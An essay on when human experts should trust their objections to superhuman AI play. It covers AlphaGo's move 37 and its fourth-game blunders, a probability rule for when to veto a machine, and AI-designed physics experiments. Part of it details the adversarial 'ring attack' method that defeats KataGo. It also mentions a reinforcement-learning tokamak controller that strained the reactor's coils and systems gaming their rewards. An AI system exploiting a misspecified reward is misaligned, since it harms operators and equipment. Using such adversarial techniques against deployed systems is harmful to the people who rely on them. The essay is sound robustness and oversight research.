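The argument depends on a property called instrumental efficiency, which Arbital, an online reference work to which Yudkowsky contributed, defines in *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you in a domain if its strategy always serves its own goals at least as well as the best strategy you can think of.

The definition compares the agent with a particular observer, so the same chess program may be efficient relative to a casual player but not relative to a grandmaster. It also doesn't require perfect play, which Go players call God's Hand. Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo fell short of perfect play, but claimed that human professionals could not tell where it did.

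Suppose a professional is sure that X is the best move and AlphaGo plays Y. AlphaGo may have blundered, X may be worse than the professional thinks, or Y may be better. If AlphaGo is efficient relative to the professional, meaning that it makes no mistakes the professional can see, then the professional must have misjudged X or Y. Yudkowsky mocked the professionals who thought they had found mistakes in AlphaGo's play.

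Yudkowsky compared people who thought they had seen AlphaGo make a mistake to people who think they can beat the stock market. Share prices in large companies are often wrong, in the sense that they later rise or fall sharply, but hardly anyone can reliably predict which way they will go. If public information made a 10% rise predictable, traders would already have bought the shares and pushed up the price. Most people who know this would doubt an uncle who boasts that he can predict General Motors's share price, and they would not need to study his charts first. Yudkowsky wanted people to be just as suspicious of claims that AlphaGo had made a mistake, even when the argument looked reasonable.

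Arbital sets out limits to the comparison. Markets price things but do not choose between plans, and nobody knows how to get a market to design a nuclear power station. Companies do choose between plans, often badly. A company's share price may jump when it fires its chief executive, because many investors had known for years that keeping him was a mistake. The mistake persisted because they had no way to profit by correcting it. In a case like that, an outsider can correctly recognise a mistake made by an organisation with far more money and staff.

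Who is probably right depends on whether some process removes the errors an outsider could find. Traders remove such errors from share prices. Self-play did the same for AlphaGo, up to a point. If its opponent exploited a weakness, AlphaGo would lose games, and training would then correct the weakness. But that opponent was another copy of AlphaGo, which might never find a weakness that both copies shared.

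A chess program from 1985 might lose to a fairly strong amateur, who could also notice habits in its play, such as moving the queen more often than winning required. By 2015 an unaided amateur could find no such habits, so the only explanation left for a strange move was that it probably led to a win. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* therefore suggests picturing the program as a time machine that looks ahead to the result of every possible move and picks one that wins. No real program is that good, but a person who cannot predict where the program will fall short has no better way to guess its moves than to imagine the time machine.

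### Why seeing the move may not help

Experts can miss a good move because there are too many to consider, but it is harder to see why they would still reject it once it is on the board.

*Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) had separated these two situations before the match. An agent is cognitively uncontainable to an observer who cannot keep all its possible strategies in mind or predict sharply what it can do. A chess program is uncontainable to a novice, even though the novice knows it won't knock over the board. Often the observer understands a strategy once the agent has used it. The Dota 2 player who lost to OpenAI Five had never imagined one of its plays, but saw at once why it was good.

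In strong cognitive uncontainability, the agent relies on knowledge that the observer lacks, so the observer would not recognise the strategy as a good one even when shown it. Yudkowsky's example is a person in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. This person could understand how running cold river water over the surfaces inside would help, but a diagram of an air conditioner would look like nonsense, because air conditioners use a relation between pressure and heat that nobody had yet discovered.

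In his essay on AlphaGo, Yudkowsky also imagined giving 11th-century engineers enormous computing power. They could search vast numbers of designs and might come across one for an air conditioner by chance. They would throw it away, because they would still be judging designs by what they knew. A working air conditioner in a hot room would convince them, as would an explanation that taught them the missing physics.

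Move 37 fits this description only loosely, because the rules of Go are fully known, and Fan Hui and Michael Redmond knew them as well as AlphaGo did. They lacked a feeling for what the stones would be worth 50 or 100 moves later. Yudkowsky wrote that Go demonstrates strong uncontainability "on a small scale". He expected far more of it in domains whose rules people do not fully know, such as the human brain.

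Experience with chess programs, called engines, is more encouraging. *The Engine Is An Oracle*, an essay on the chess site Lichess, is by a player who plays four fast games a day and then reviews them with an engine. The player could not remember when the engine had last recommended a move that made no sense. Most recommendations looked obviously right as soon as they appeared, and playing a few moves against the engine nearly always made the others clear. If that is typical, strong uncontainability is rare in chess for a good player who can try out moves against the engine.

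It may be typical only of large mistakes, though. The essay tells readers to concentrate on moves where the engine's evaluation swings widely, and not to worry about choices between moves that it scores within half a point of each other. Players can usually find the cause of a large swing by trying out the moves. Move 37 was a choice between moves of nearly equal value, so trying out a few replies would have shown the commentators very little.

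An expert's bafflement also isn't a sign that a move is good. In the 2015 entry, Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI can be less competent than people and still be hard for them to predict, because it searches among options they find difficult to think about. He thought this could explain most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things.

### Superhuman with bugs

AlphaGo's defeat in the fourth game weakened the argument, because some of its strange moves in that game really were bad. Yudkowsky now thought AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", meaning that most of its stupid-looking moves were too clever for people to understand but a few were just stupid. He used "Kasparov Window" for the stage when a machine is partly superhuman but still has flaws that a person can learn to exploit, and said this stage might last longer than he had thought. A machine at that stage isn't efficient,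 so an expert can't assume that its apparent blunders are good moves.

He kept his view on chess. Chess programs had been superhuman and free of such bugs for years, he wrote, and he would still laugh at the suggestion that even the smartest human could see a flaw in their play unaided. Arbital's entry on efficiency is more cautious. According to the entry, even modern chess programs are not so advanced that every apparent mistake must be secretly clever. It advises an ordinary person to treat a chess program as efficient, but makes an exception for an International Grandmaster with hours to think about the game.

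These two views differ less than they seem to, since a grandmaster who studies a position for hours is doing more than looking with the naked eye. But the exception matters, because people who wonder whether to believe an expert over a machine usually have in mind someone like that grandmaster. *The Engine Is An Oracle* is closer to Yudkowsky's view. It calls the engine "almost never wrong" but allows that the engine still fails in a few kinds of position.

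A commenter on the Arbital entry objected more broadly that hardly any argument about advanced AI needs to assume efficiency. People mostly worry about systems that are smarter than humans in some ways, and the commenter saw no reason why the safety problem, or the economic value of these systems, should change in kind once they became smarter in every way. The reply conceded that efficiency is "often overpowered as an assumption for the conclusion being offered". But it defended efficiency as a plausible result of enough cognitive power, and as a quick answer to anyone who predicts that a very capable AI will follow a plan when a human can easily think of a better one.

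The commenter's point also applies to move 37. If AlphaGo made few mistakes and the commentators often objected to good moves, that would have been reason enough to doubt them, even if they could sometimes catch a real mistake.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2025 with a short story about a small-town chess player called Mr. Humman. Humman believes he is in the "top tier" of chess, where no player is really better than any other, and he gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting International Master. A young woman tells him that he would need a rating of 2330 for those odds. Humman loses. He tells the master that he at first thought one of the master's moves was a mistake, and offers to team up so that each can make up for the other's weaknesses. The woman later says that other masters might well find weaknesses in the visitor's play, but this doesn't mean Humman could.

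Some readers complained that Humman was too ridiculous to stand for any real person who disagrees with Yudkowsky. Another reader raised the more technical objection that the quality of a move may depend on the opponent. A move could be strong against a patient player and weak against an aggressive one, so that styles beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The same reader supplied most of the answer. Chess is a finite game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and by a theorem of game theory, every such game has a strategy no opponent can exploit. Work from DeepMind also suggests that these circles of styles shrink as players get stronger.

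The story's example is easy to judge because public chess ratings show how much weaker Humman is than the master. It was harder to tell whether AlphaGo was stronger than the people who doubted move 37, because they were among the best Go players in the world and AlphaGo had played only one public game against an opponent of that class.

### Working out the odds

Efficiency gives the same answer every time, which is that the expert is wrong. For a machine that sometimes blunders, the answer has to be a probability, and three quantities determine it:

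- *e* is the share of the machine's moves that are real errors.
- *h* is the chance that the expert objects to a move that is an error.
- *f* is the chance that the expert objects to a move that is sound.

Out of all the machine's moves, a share *eh* are errors that the expert objects to, and a share (1 − *e*)*f* are sound moves that the expert objects to. The probability *p* that a move is an error, given that the expert has objected to it, is the first share divided by the total:

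*p = eh / (eh + (1 − e)f)*

An expert might catch 60% of real errors and wrongly object to 5% of sound moves. If the machine makes an error on 2% of its moves, then in 1,000 moves it makes 20 errors, and the expert catches 12 of them. The expert also objects to 49 of the 980 sound moves. Only 12 of these 61 objections are right, so *p* is about 0.20. If the machine instead makes an error on 20% of its moves, the same expert catches 120 of the 200 errors and objects to 40 sound moves, so *p* is 0.75. The expert is equally skilled in both cases, but most objections to the better machine's moves are wrong because it makes so few errors.

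The strength of the objection as evidence depends on the ratio of *h* to *f*, which is 12 in this example. If *h* and *f* are equal, the expert objects to good and bad moves equally often, and *p* equals *e*. Yudkowsky made a similar claim about the professionals and AlphaGo, that AlphaGo did make errors but the professionals could not pick them out.

All these values are illustrative. To measure real ones for Go, a researcher could ask professionals to mark doubtful moves in a machine's games without telling them who won, and then check every move with a much stronger program, including the unmarked ones, to find the errors the professionals missed. The researcher would also have to decide how much a move must lose before it counts as an error.

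The closest thing to a measurement of *e* for Go comes from the thesis that tested KataGo against an exact solver, where KataGo failed 9.2% of the time. With that value and the same imaginary expert, *p* would be about 0.55, little better than a coin toss. But the test used endgame positions that can be solved exactly, and KataGo's error rate may be very different in an ordinary game.

In the second game, professionals admired move 15, which ELF rates as an error, and some objected to move 37, which KataGo rates as sound. Two moves are too few to estimate anything, but we would expect this pattern if professionals could not tell AlphaGo's errors from its good moves.

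The values of *e*, *h* and *f* also vary with the kind of move. Move 37 broke a rule that Go players learn as children, so many professionals would have objected to such a move, good or bad. Suppose they would object to 90% of such moves that are errors and 60% of those that are sound. With *e* at 0.02, *p* falls to 0.03. In sharp fights, where a professional can still sometimes out-calculate a program, *e* and *h* are probably higher and *f* lower, so the same professional's objection is much more likely to be right.

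The commentators also did not know *e*. Anyone who still believed the pre-match forecasts of an easy win for Lee would have expected AlphaGo to make errors regularly, and at an error rate of 20% the imaginary expert's objections are right three times out of four. AlphaGo's win in the first game was a reason to lower the estimated error rate, but it was only one game. Suspecting a mistake was reasonable on the evidence the commentators had that afternoon. Yudkowsky wrote after AlphaGo had won twice, and KataGo's analysis came years later.

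### When to step in

An expert who has the power to stop the machine needs to know more than *p*, because the two possible mistakes may have very different costs. Let *L* be the loss if the move is an error and the expert lets it stand. Let *G* be the gain forgone if the move is sound and the expert stops it. Letting the move stand has an expected cost of *pL*, and stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*G*. The expert should therefore step in when

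*pL > (1 − p)G*

Let *p* be the chance that the move is a mistake, *L* the loss from letting a mistake stand, and *G* the loss from stopping a good move. If *p* is 0.2 and *L* equals *G*, letting the move stand loses 0.2*G* on average and stopping it loses 0.8*G*, so the move should stand. If *L* is 100 times *G*, letting the move stand loses 20*G* on average, so the expert should stop it. The two average losses are equal when *L* is four times *G*. When *L* is 100 times *G*, stepping in makes sense whenever *p* is above about 1%.

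An expert can therefore be right to stop a move even when the objection is probably wrong. In the example with 61 objections, an expert who acts on all of them stops 49 sound moves and prevents 12 errors. If the stakes are 100 to 1, this saves 1,200*G* and loses 49*G*. If the stakes are equal, it saves only 12*G* and still loses 49*G*, so it would be better not to object.

Both *L* and *G* depend on what happens instead of the move. If the machine plays its second choice, *G* is the gap between the best move and the second best, which was close to zero for move 37. Suppose that a blunder would have lowered AlphaGo's chance of winning by ten percentage points, and a needless veto by one. The expert should then veto the move when *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. A veto would have been right if the expert put the chance of a blunder at 20%, but not at 3%.

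If the expert picks the replacement, that move may be an error too, and the veto would then prevent less of the loss than it seemed to, or even make things worse. A professional who replaced AlphaGo's move at every objection would increasingly be playing the game in AlphaGo's place.

The rule does not always favour caution either. In Blay's medical example, a life is at stake whether the doctors follow the machine's strange advice or reject it. *L* and *G* are therefore roughly equal, and the doctors should overrule the machine only if they are more likely to be right than wrong. A veto looks safer mainly because people tend to blame a doctor more for giving a harmful treatment than for failing to give a helpful one.

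### What the rule needs

This reasoning requires a believable value for *e*, which has to come from the machine's record in the same domain. AlphaGo's victories at Go were no evidence about a machine's reliability in medicine. Even within one domain, a record of wins may not reveal errors that cluster in a few kinds of situation, because a machine that rarely meets those situations will still win nearly all its games.

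The record in Go is also unusually easy to interpret because both players can see the whole board. In other fields, the expert may have information that the machine lacks. To count as efficient in Arbital's sense, an agent must be able to learn a model of the world that predicts at least as well as any human's, and most useful software falls well short of that. One reader of the Arbital entry guessed that when Google Maps directions look stupid, there is about a 40% chance that they are. The guess comes from everyday experience, but it is plausible because a driver can see a closed road that may not be on the map yet. At 40%, a driver should ignore stupid-looking directions whenever following bad ones would do more than one and a half times as much harm as ignoring good ones.

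The machine must also be pursuing the goal that the expert cares about. Efficiency is measured by the agent's own preferences, and alignment writers often illustrate it with a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If it were perfectly efficient, nobody would find a better way to make paperclips, but a person who objected that its plan was terrible for human beings would still be right.

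AlphaGo and the professionals judged moves by the same standard, which was whether they helped to win. If a sponsor had paid AlphaGo's team a bonus for every point of its winning margin, a professional could have objected correctly to many of its safe, point-losing moves, and its record of victories would not have shown that the objections were wrong. An error in the formula has to mean a move that is bad by the expert's standard. If designers rewarded a system for the wrong thing, its success at its own task does not show how often it makes such errors. Further training may make the system better at that task while also making the expert's objections right more often.

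## When did the machine's strange moves turn out to be mistakes?

In the fourth game, on 13 March, three days after move 37, AlphaGo again played moves that professionals took for blunders, and this time the professionals were right. AlphaGo had won the first three games, and anyone who had watched them had good reason to doubt an expert who claimed to see a mistake.

### The fourth game

Lee, playing White, took territory around the edges and let AlphaGo build a large area of influence in the centre. He then had to break into that area or lose. At move 78 he played a wedge, placing a stone directly between two enemy stones in the middle of AlphaGo's position. Gu Li called it a divine move. Hassabis posted during the game that AlphaGo's reply, move 79, was the mistake. The value network's estimate of AlphaGo's chance of winning was still about 70% at that point and collapsed only around move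 87.

AlphaGo's prior for move 78 was only one in ten thousand, so its search had probably hardly examined the wedge before Lee played it, and AlphaGo had no reason to avoid the position. AlphaGo must also have misjudged the fight that followed, because even when it could search from the position after Lee's move, it chose the wrong reply and kept a high estimate of its chances.

AlphaGo's worst-looking moves came after its estimated chance of winning fell. David Ormerod, a Go writer cited in Wikipedia's account of the match, described moves 87 to 101 as typical mistakes of programs that use AlphaGo's kind of search. When every sensible move seems to lose, the move with the highest estimated chance of winning may be a threat that works only if the opponent overlooks the obvious answer. A professional will not overlook it, and each failed threat leaves the program worse off. AlphaGo resigned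 after Lee's move 180.

Go players who have checked move 78 with later programs generally report that, despite its reputation, the wedge fails if Black answers correctly. Lee himself attributed his win to a bug in AlphaGo when he retired in 2019. The wedge still wasn't a bad choice, because if Lee was losing, he needed AlphaGo to make a mistake, and the move was hard to answer correctly. When AlphaGo needed a mistake from Lee later in the game, it played moves that he could answer correctly at once.

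In the earlier games, AlphaGo had tended to stay nearly level with Lee, which Yudkowsky took as a sign of very efficient play. After AlphaGo lost this game, he suggested that the tendency might instead be a quirk of its search method.

### An opponent trained to find mistakes

AlphaGo's errors in the fourth game might have been faults of an early program that more training would remove. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested whether KataGo, which is far stronger than the AlphaGo that played Lee, still made mistakes that a person could see.

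The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from its losses, rather than against itself, and trained only on its own moves in those games. While searching for a move, it could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's internal settings. Training started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary began to win.

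The first adversary exploited a technicality in scoring. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The adversary secured one corner and left stones scattered through the rest of the board, which KataGo controlled. Human players would usually agree that those stones were dead and remove them. Under the computer rules that KataGo was trained to use, the stones stayed on the board, and KataGo got no points for the territory around them. KataGo passed too early, the adversary passed as well, and KataGo lost. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. When Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, the same adversary lost every game.

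Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the repaired program and got a much more serious attack. The new adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unrepaired KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which they estimate it is much stronger than the best human players. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

### The blunder

A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary starts by placing a few stones that look almost certain to be captured. KataGo surrounds them with a closed ring of its own stones. Over the next hundred moves or more, the adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could capture the few stones inside the ring, which would give the ring enough space to survive. It plays elsewhere instead, and the adversary fills the last empty points and captures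 the whole ring.

An expert player on the team said that even someone who had played for only a few months might find the saving move. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

The adversary is otherwise a poor Go player. A novice who co-wrote the paper beat it by 36.5 points and by 65.5 points, and it earned a beginner's rank over more than 2,300 games on a public server. So the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and beginners beat the adversary. DeepMind's work had suggested that such circles should shrink as players get stronger, but this one includes a program stronger than any human.

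People can also carry out the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author whom the paper describes as a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the same server. That program had no connection with the team. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would be virtually certain to beat anyone. Others have since used ring attacks against several more Go programs.

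The network seems to misjudge groups of stones that form rings. KataGo's developer suggested that it learns to decide whether a group is safe by looking at small areas, which fails for a large group that loops back on itself. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested a different network that they had trained. They built a small position in which Black was winning but White's stones formed a ring, and the network estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9%. When they swapped one stone, which broke the ring and left Black still winning, the estimate fell to 1.7%.

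### What happened when people tried to fix it

Giving KataGo more time to search helps, but not enough. In ten positions where it had one last chance to save the game, KataGo chose a wrong move in all ten after searching about 1,600 positions, but a winning move in eight after searching 500,000. During training against opponents that searched more, however, the adversary learned to set traps in which the fatal mistake came further ahead of the capture, so KataGo had to look further ahead to detect the danger. In five positions from games against a KataGo that searched a million positions per move, KataGo did not find the right move even after searching a billion.

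In December 2022, KataGo's developer began training it to resist the ring attack by starting a small share of its games against itself from positions in which such an attack was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning against versions that used even a little search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games with a variation on the same attack.

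Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others of their own. For one, they alternated over nine rounds between training KataGo to resist the latest adversary and training the adversary to beat the updated KataGo. For the other, they replaced KataGo's usual type of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. If the old design had caused the blunder, the new one should have avoided it.

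| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| The same | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more again | 4,096 | 75% |
| The same | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after the nine-round arms race | 4,096 | 59% |
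| The same | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Each version of KataGo faced a different adversary, so the rising win rates against it between 2023 and 2024 do not mean that the training made it weaker. In every row except the first two, the adversary had trained further against the defended program. The defences worked well against attacks the program had already met, but not against new variations. A human player who knows how to escape one ring can escape nearly any variation of it.

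The arms race made some attacks harder. One new adversary won 81% of games against the final program when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. The transformer result is evidence against the network's design being the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead, since both copies of the program have the same weakness. They also cite a hybrid of the two network types that resisted ring positions better but was still vulnerable.

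Another adversary, which didn't use a ring, got the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. KataGo's play depended on taking a stone back at once, but a rule against repeating an earlier position made that illegal, and the adversary's dead group came back to life. The attack worked in 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but much less often when it searched more. Pelrine could reproduce it only when KataGo barely searched, whereas he beat the same version at 4,096 positions per move with a large ring attack on his third attempt.

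These failures led Tseng and colleagues to define a standard they call human robustness. A program meets it if there is no point in a game where an ordinary skilled player could take over and consistently, on purpose, get a substantially better result. None of the defended programs met it. The definition lets an all-knowing observer choose when the human takes over, but a real supervisor would have to notice the right moment unaided. Anyone watching the board can do this easily with rings, but it may be the hardest part in other kinds of position.

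### Which objections were right?

The commentators' doubts about move 37 concerned broad judgement, where programs are strongest. KataGo's developer says it is unheard of for a human to beat them by building up small, long-term advantages more skilfully. Move 78 instead started a sharp fight, where professionals can still sometimes out-calculate the top programs.

The ring attack is different because escaping it takes hardly any calculation. KataGo fails against it because such rings are rare in ordinary games and its training had not prepared it for one. An expert's objection is therefore worth more when it rests on a concrete sequence of moves or when the position is unlike those the program has practised. "AlphaGo gave away too much territory" is a much weaker objection than "those stones will be captured in six moves", which anyone can check by playing them out.

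The cases can be sorted by what the experts thought and what later evidence showed.

| | Later evidence: a mistake | Later evidence: sound |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts called it a mistake** | AlphaGo's moves after 87 in the fourth game; KataGo's failure to save its ring | Move 37 |
| **Experts did not call it a mistake** | Move 15 of the second game | Most of AlphaGo's other moves |

The evidence is stronger for some of these mistakes than for others. A captured ring is clear evidence, since anyone can see the stones come off the board. Strong players judged AlphaGo's late moves in the fourth game to be mistakes, and a known weakness of its search method supports their judgement. Losing the game does not show that each of those moves was bad, because AlphaGo was already in trouble when it played them. Move 15 counts as a mistake mainly because of ELF's estimates, which are less conclusive.

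### Why the mistakes are less famous

Writers on AI mostly take their example from the top right cell. A surprising move that turns out well makes a good story about the limits of human expertise, whereas a move that looks bad and is bad seems to need no explanation. Dharna and colleagues open their stories of superhuman performance with move 37, which they say "defied centuries of conventional wisdom". Most of their collection is about failures in which a system earned reward in a way its designers had not intended. AlphaGo's errors in the fourth game were different, because its reward was exactly right and it still played badly.

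Go players remember even the fourth game for Lee's move 78, and hardly anyone outside Go could name any of the bad moves AlphaGo played afterwards. If AlphaGo had won that game too, commentators might have looked for a deeper purpose behind those moves.

This is a selection effect. The examples people hear about are not a fair sample of the cases that occurred, so they cannot show how often experts are right. In the earlier calculation, the imaginary expert wrongly objected to about as many sound moves by the better machine as by the worse one. Most of the expert's objections were wrong for the better machine and right for the worse one, but a writer who collected only the wrong objections could not see that difference.

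Research on adversaries has the opposite bias. Wang and colleagues searched for KataGo's worst mistakes and trained a program to produce them repeatedly, so the program's 97% win rate is poor evidence of how often KataGo blunders in normal play. Players had used KataGo for years as an opponent and to analyse games, and as far as the team knew, none had exploited these weaknesses. Someone who knew only the ring attack would trust KataGo too little when analysing an ordinary opening. Knowing only move 37 would lead them to trust it too much when it was about to lose a ring.

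## Has AI produced "move 37 moments" in science?

Science is a natural place to look for more cases like move 37, because an experiment or a proof can show whether the AI was right. Hassabis says that AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind program that writes and improves computer code, has already produced such a moment in mathematics. But move 37 became famous because experts first took it for a mistake, and no expert had done that with most of the scientific results that people put forward. The closest parallel is a less well-known design for a quantum physics experiment. The physicist whose team wrote the software that produced it was convinced that the design was wrong.

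### What people mean by the phrase

Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, uses "Move 37" for an insight that people would not have conceived of, according to a summary of his remarks in TBPN Digest (2025). He doesn't count a model solving in twenty minutes a problem that would have taken a researcher three months, because that saves time without making a conceptual leap. Brockman also thinks the case for investing in AI doesn't depend on such leaps, since making scientific discovery even 2% faster would be enormously valuable.

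Other uses of the comparison are looser. *Scientific Superintelligence* (2026), by Lila Sciences, a company that builds AI systems to run laboratories, compares the present with both Deep Blue's victory and move 37, and announces "the equivalent moment for all of science". This is weak evidence that the moment has come, because Lila is describing its own line of business.

These uses are all about originality. They leave out the experts' mistake, which is why alignment writers took up the example. A result in science is a real parallel to move 37 if it passes three tests:

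- Experts saw the proposal before they knew the result, and thought it wrong or unpromising.
- An independent check later upheld it.
- The idea was not already in the literature.

To count as a "move 37 moment", a scientific result must be correct and fairly new, and experts must have doubted it. It doesn't need to be revolutionary, because move 37 itself qualifies even though other moves were about as good and human play offered some precedent for it.

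### The design that looked like a bug

In the mid-2010s Mario Krenn, a doctoral student of the Vienna physicist Anton Zeilinger, wrote a program called MELVIN to design experiments with light. He wanted to produce complicated forms of entanglement, in which several particles share one quantum state, so that measuring one fixes the result for the others. MELVIN combined lasers, crystals, beam splitters and other standard parts at random and calculated what each arrangement would produce. It kept the useful arrangements as building blocks for later designs. Within hours it solved a problem that Krenn and three colleagues had failed to solve in months. APS Physics' *Computer Chooses Quantum Experiments* reports that it produced 51 designs in all.

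Krenn gave MELVIN two crystals, each able to emit a pair of photons with three-dimensional entanglement. If colours stand for the possible states, the photons in such a pair are both red, both green or both blue. Two pairs allow 3 × 3 = 9 combinations, so Krenn assumed that nine dimensions was the limit, but MELVIN found a state with ten. Krenn told Scientific American (*AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived*) that he first thought the program had a bug, "because the solution cannot exist".

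Krenn had assumed that each crystal would emit one pair of photons. Dharna and colleagues explain that MELVIN had arranged the parts so that either the first crystal emitted all four photons or the second one did, with the two possibilities in a quantum superposition. Which crystal the photons came from then became another property that could be entangled, and this made the tenth dimension possible.

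The technique was older than MELVIN. Leonard Mandel and two colleagues at the University of Rochester had devised one version in 1991, and Zeilinger, Krenn's supervisor, had devised another in 1994, although the idea later baffled both him and Krenn. Krenn did not know about Mandel's experiment. But the earlier experiments were much simpler, and Aephraim Steinberg, a physicist at the University of Toronto who did not work on the project, told Scientific American that as far as he knew no human had thought of MELVIN's generalisation in the decades since.

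According to quantum theory, the design should work. Physicists in China, working with Krenn, later put a generalised version with four crystals on a single chip and collected data for more than 16 hours. The Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light lists other laboratory experiments based on MELVIN's solutions.

A later program from Krenn's team produced a closer match to move 37. It designed an experiment for entanglement swapping, which starts with two pairs of entangled photons, A with B and C with D. An experimenter measures B and C together in a particular way, and A and D become entangled although they have never interacted. Zeilinger and his colleagues had worked out a way to do this in 1993. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, Krenn recalls that his student Sören Arlt used the program to look for the best method and got a design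 that looked nothing like Zeilinger's. Krenn said he "was convinced that it must be wrong."

The program, PyTheus, represents every possible experiment of a given size as a network of points and lines. It measures how far the output is from the state the physicists want and adjusts the network until the difference is zero. The design it found used ideas from another area, multiphoton interference, and was simpler than Zeilinger's. Krenn's team checked it with a separate mathematical analysis. In December 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University built a working version of the experiment.

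This case clearly passes the first two tests and passes the third fairly well, since the ingredients were known but the design was new. The evidence for the expert's doubt is weaker than for move 37, because it comes from Krenn's own recollection after the design had succeeded, whereas millions of people could watch the Go commentators misjudge the move. Krenn was also doubting software that his own team had written, and research software often has bugs. We can't say whether his suspicion was usually right without knowing how many other strange designs turned out to be errors.

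MELVIN was also far from being a superhuman physicist. Much of its search was trying combinations at random and saving the useful ones, which fits Yudkowsky's point that a machine can baffle experts without being more competent than they are.

### A ridiculous detector and a worrying controller

Rana Adhikari, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, used Krenn's software to look for improvements to LIGO, a pair of observatories that detect gravitational waves by bouncing lasers along four-kilometre arms. At first the designs were too messy to understand. His team found a way to simplify them, but one design still baffled the researchers. Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that he would have called it ridiculous if a student had brought it to him.

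The design sends the light around an extra three-kilometre ring before it reaches the detector. The team needed months to understand why this helps. The design probably relies on principles for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had identified decades earlier but nobody had tested. Adhikari estimates that LIGO would have been 10 to 15% more sensitive if its builders had known about the design.

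That would be a large gain for an instrument that, as Steinberg points out, thousands of people have thought about for 40 years. But it is an estimate, and the LIGO design is supported by calculation, whereas the swapping design has worked in a laboratory. Adhikari's remark about the student is also hypothetical. He knew the design had scored well in the software before he tried to understand it, much as Michael Redmond knew who had won by the time he talked about move 37.

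Experts also objected to a machine's strategy in nuclear fusion, this time with good reason. Dharna and colleagues describe a DeepMind project to control a tokamak, a reactor that holds extremely hot gas in place with magnetic coils. The physicists who ran the reactor doubted that a neural network could replace the controllers they had spent years perfecting. They were astonished when a controller trained by reinforcement learning kept the gas stable for two seconds.

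The controller did this partly with coils that served a different purpose. An engineer would have avoided using them this way because it put a heavy mechanical strain on the reactor. The physicists agreed that the strategy was new and effective, but asked the team never to use it again. The team removed the controller's access to those coils, retrained it, and got stable control without the strain.

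The physicists were wrong about whether the approach could work, but right that nobody should use this version of it. The strategy could succeed at its stated task and still be a mistake because the reward had not included wear on the machine.

### Mathematical results that nobody had rejected

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices, which are grids of numbers, with 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The method taught in schools takes 64, because each of the 16 entries in the product is a sum of four products. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles the 4 × 4 case with 49. A programmer can cut a large matrix into blocks and reuse AlphaEvolve's method at every level, so the saving compounds.

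Hassabis calls AlphaEvolve's method with 48 multiplications novel, and anyone can check it by doing the algebra. But he does not claim that experts saw the method and thought it was wrong. Mathematicians wanted such a method but did not have one, so the result is an example of successful search and a poor example of experts misjudging a decision.

FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system, did something similar with the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a many-dimensional grid with no three on a line. A language model wrote short programs that ranked the points, another program used the ranking to build a set, and an automatic check confirmed that no three points lined up. Alex Novikov, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the team had not expected FunSearch to do so well. The team then noticed that one program treated certain rearrangements of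 the coordinates as equivalent. When they restricted the search to sets with that symmetry, they got the largest improvement in 20 years to the known lower bound for the problem. The researchers learned something from the program that they could apply at once, unlike the commentators who saw move 37.

A result from May 2026, in which an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, comes closer to contradicting experts. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitable square grid gives a count only slightly larger than *n*, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. Most mathematicians felt that he was probably right, according to ScienceAlert's *Stunning AI Solution For 80-Year-Old Problem Shocks Mathematicians*.

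The model used algebraic number theory to construct an infinite family of arrangements that beat the grid. Alberto's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes OpenAI calling the gain a "polynomial improvement", which means that the number of pairs grows at least as fast as *n* to the power 1 + *δ*, for some fixed *δ* above zero. Under Erdős's conjecture, the excess over 1 would shrink towards zero. Small examples would not have revealed the improvement. Will Sawin, a mathematician, improved the result within days, and his construction reportedly starts to help only when the number of points reaches about a one followed by two million zeros.

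Here the experts were mistaken about the conjecture, but they accepted the model's argument when they read it. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, wrote that he would have recommended such a paper to a leading journal without hesitation. The case would be closer to move 37 if a mathematician had read the outline of the proof, said that it could not work, and then learned that it did.

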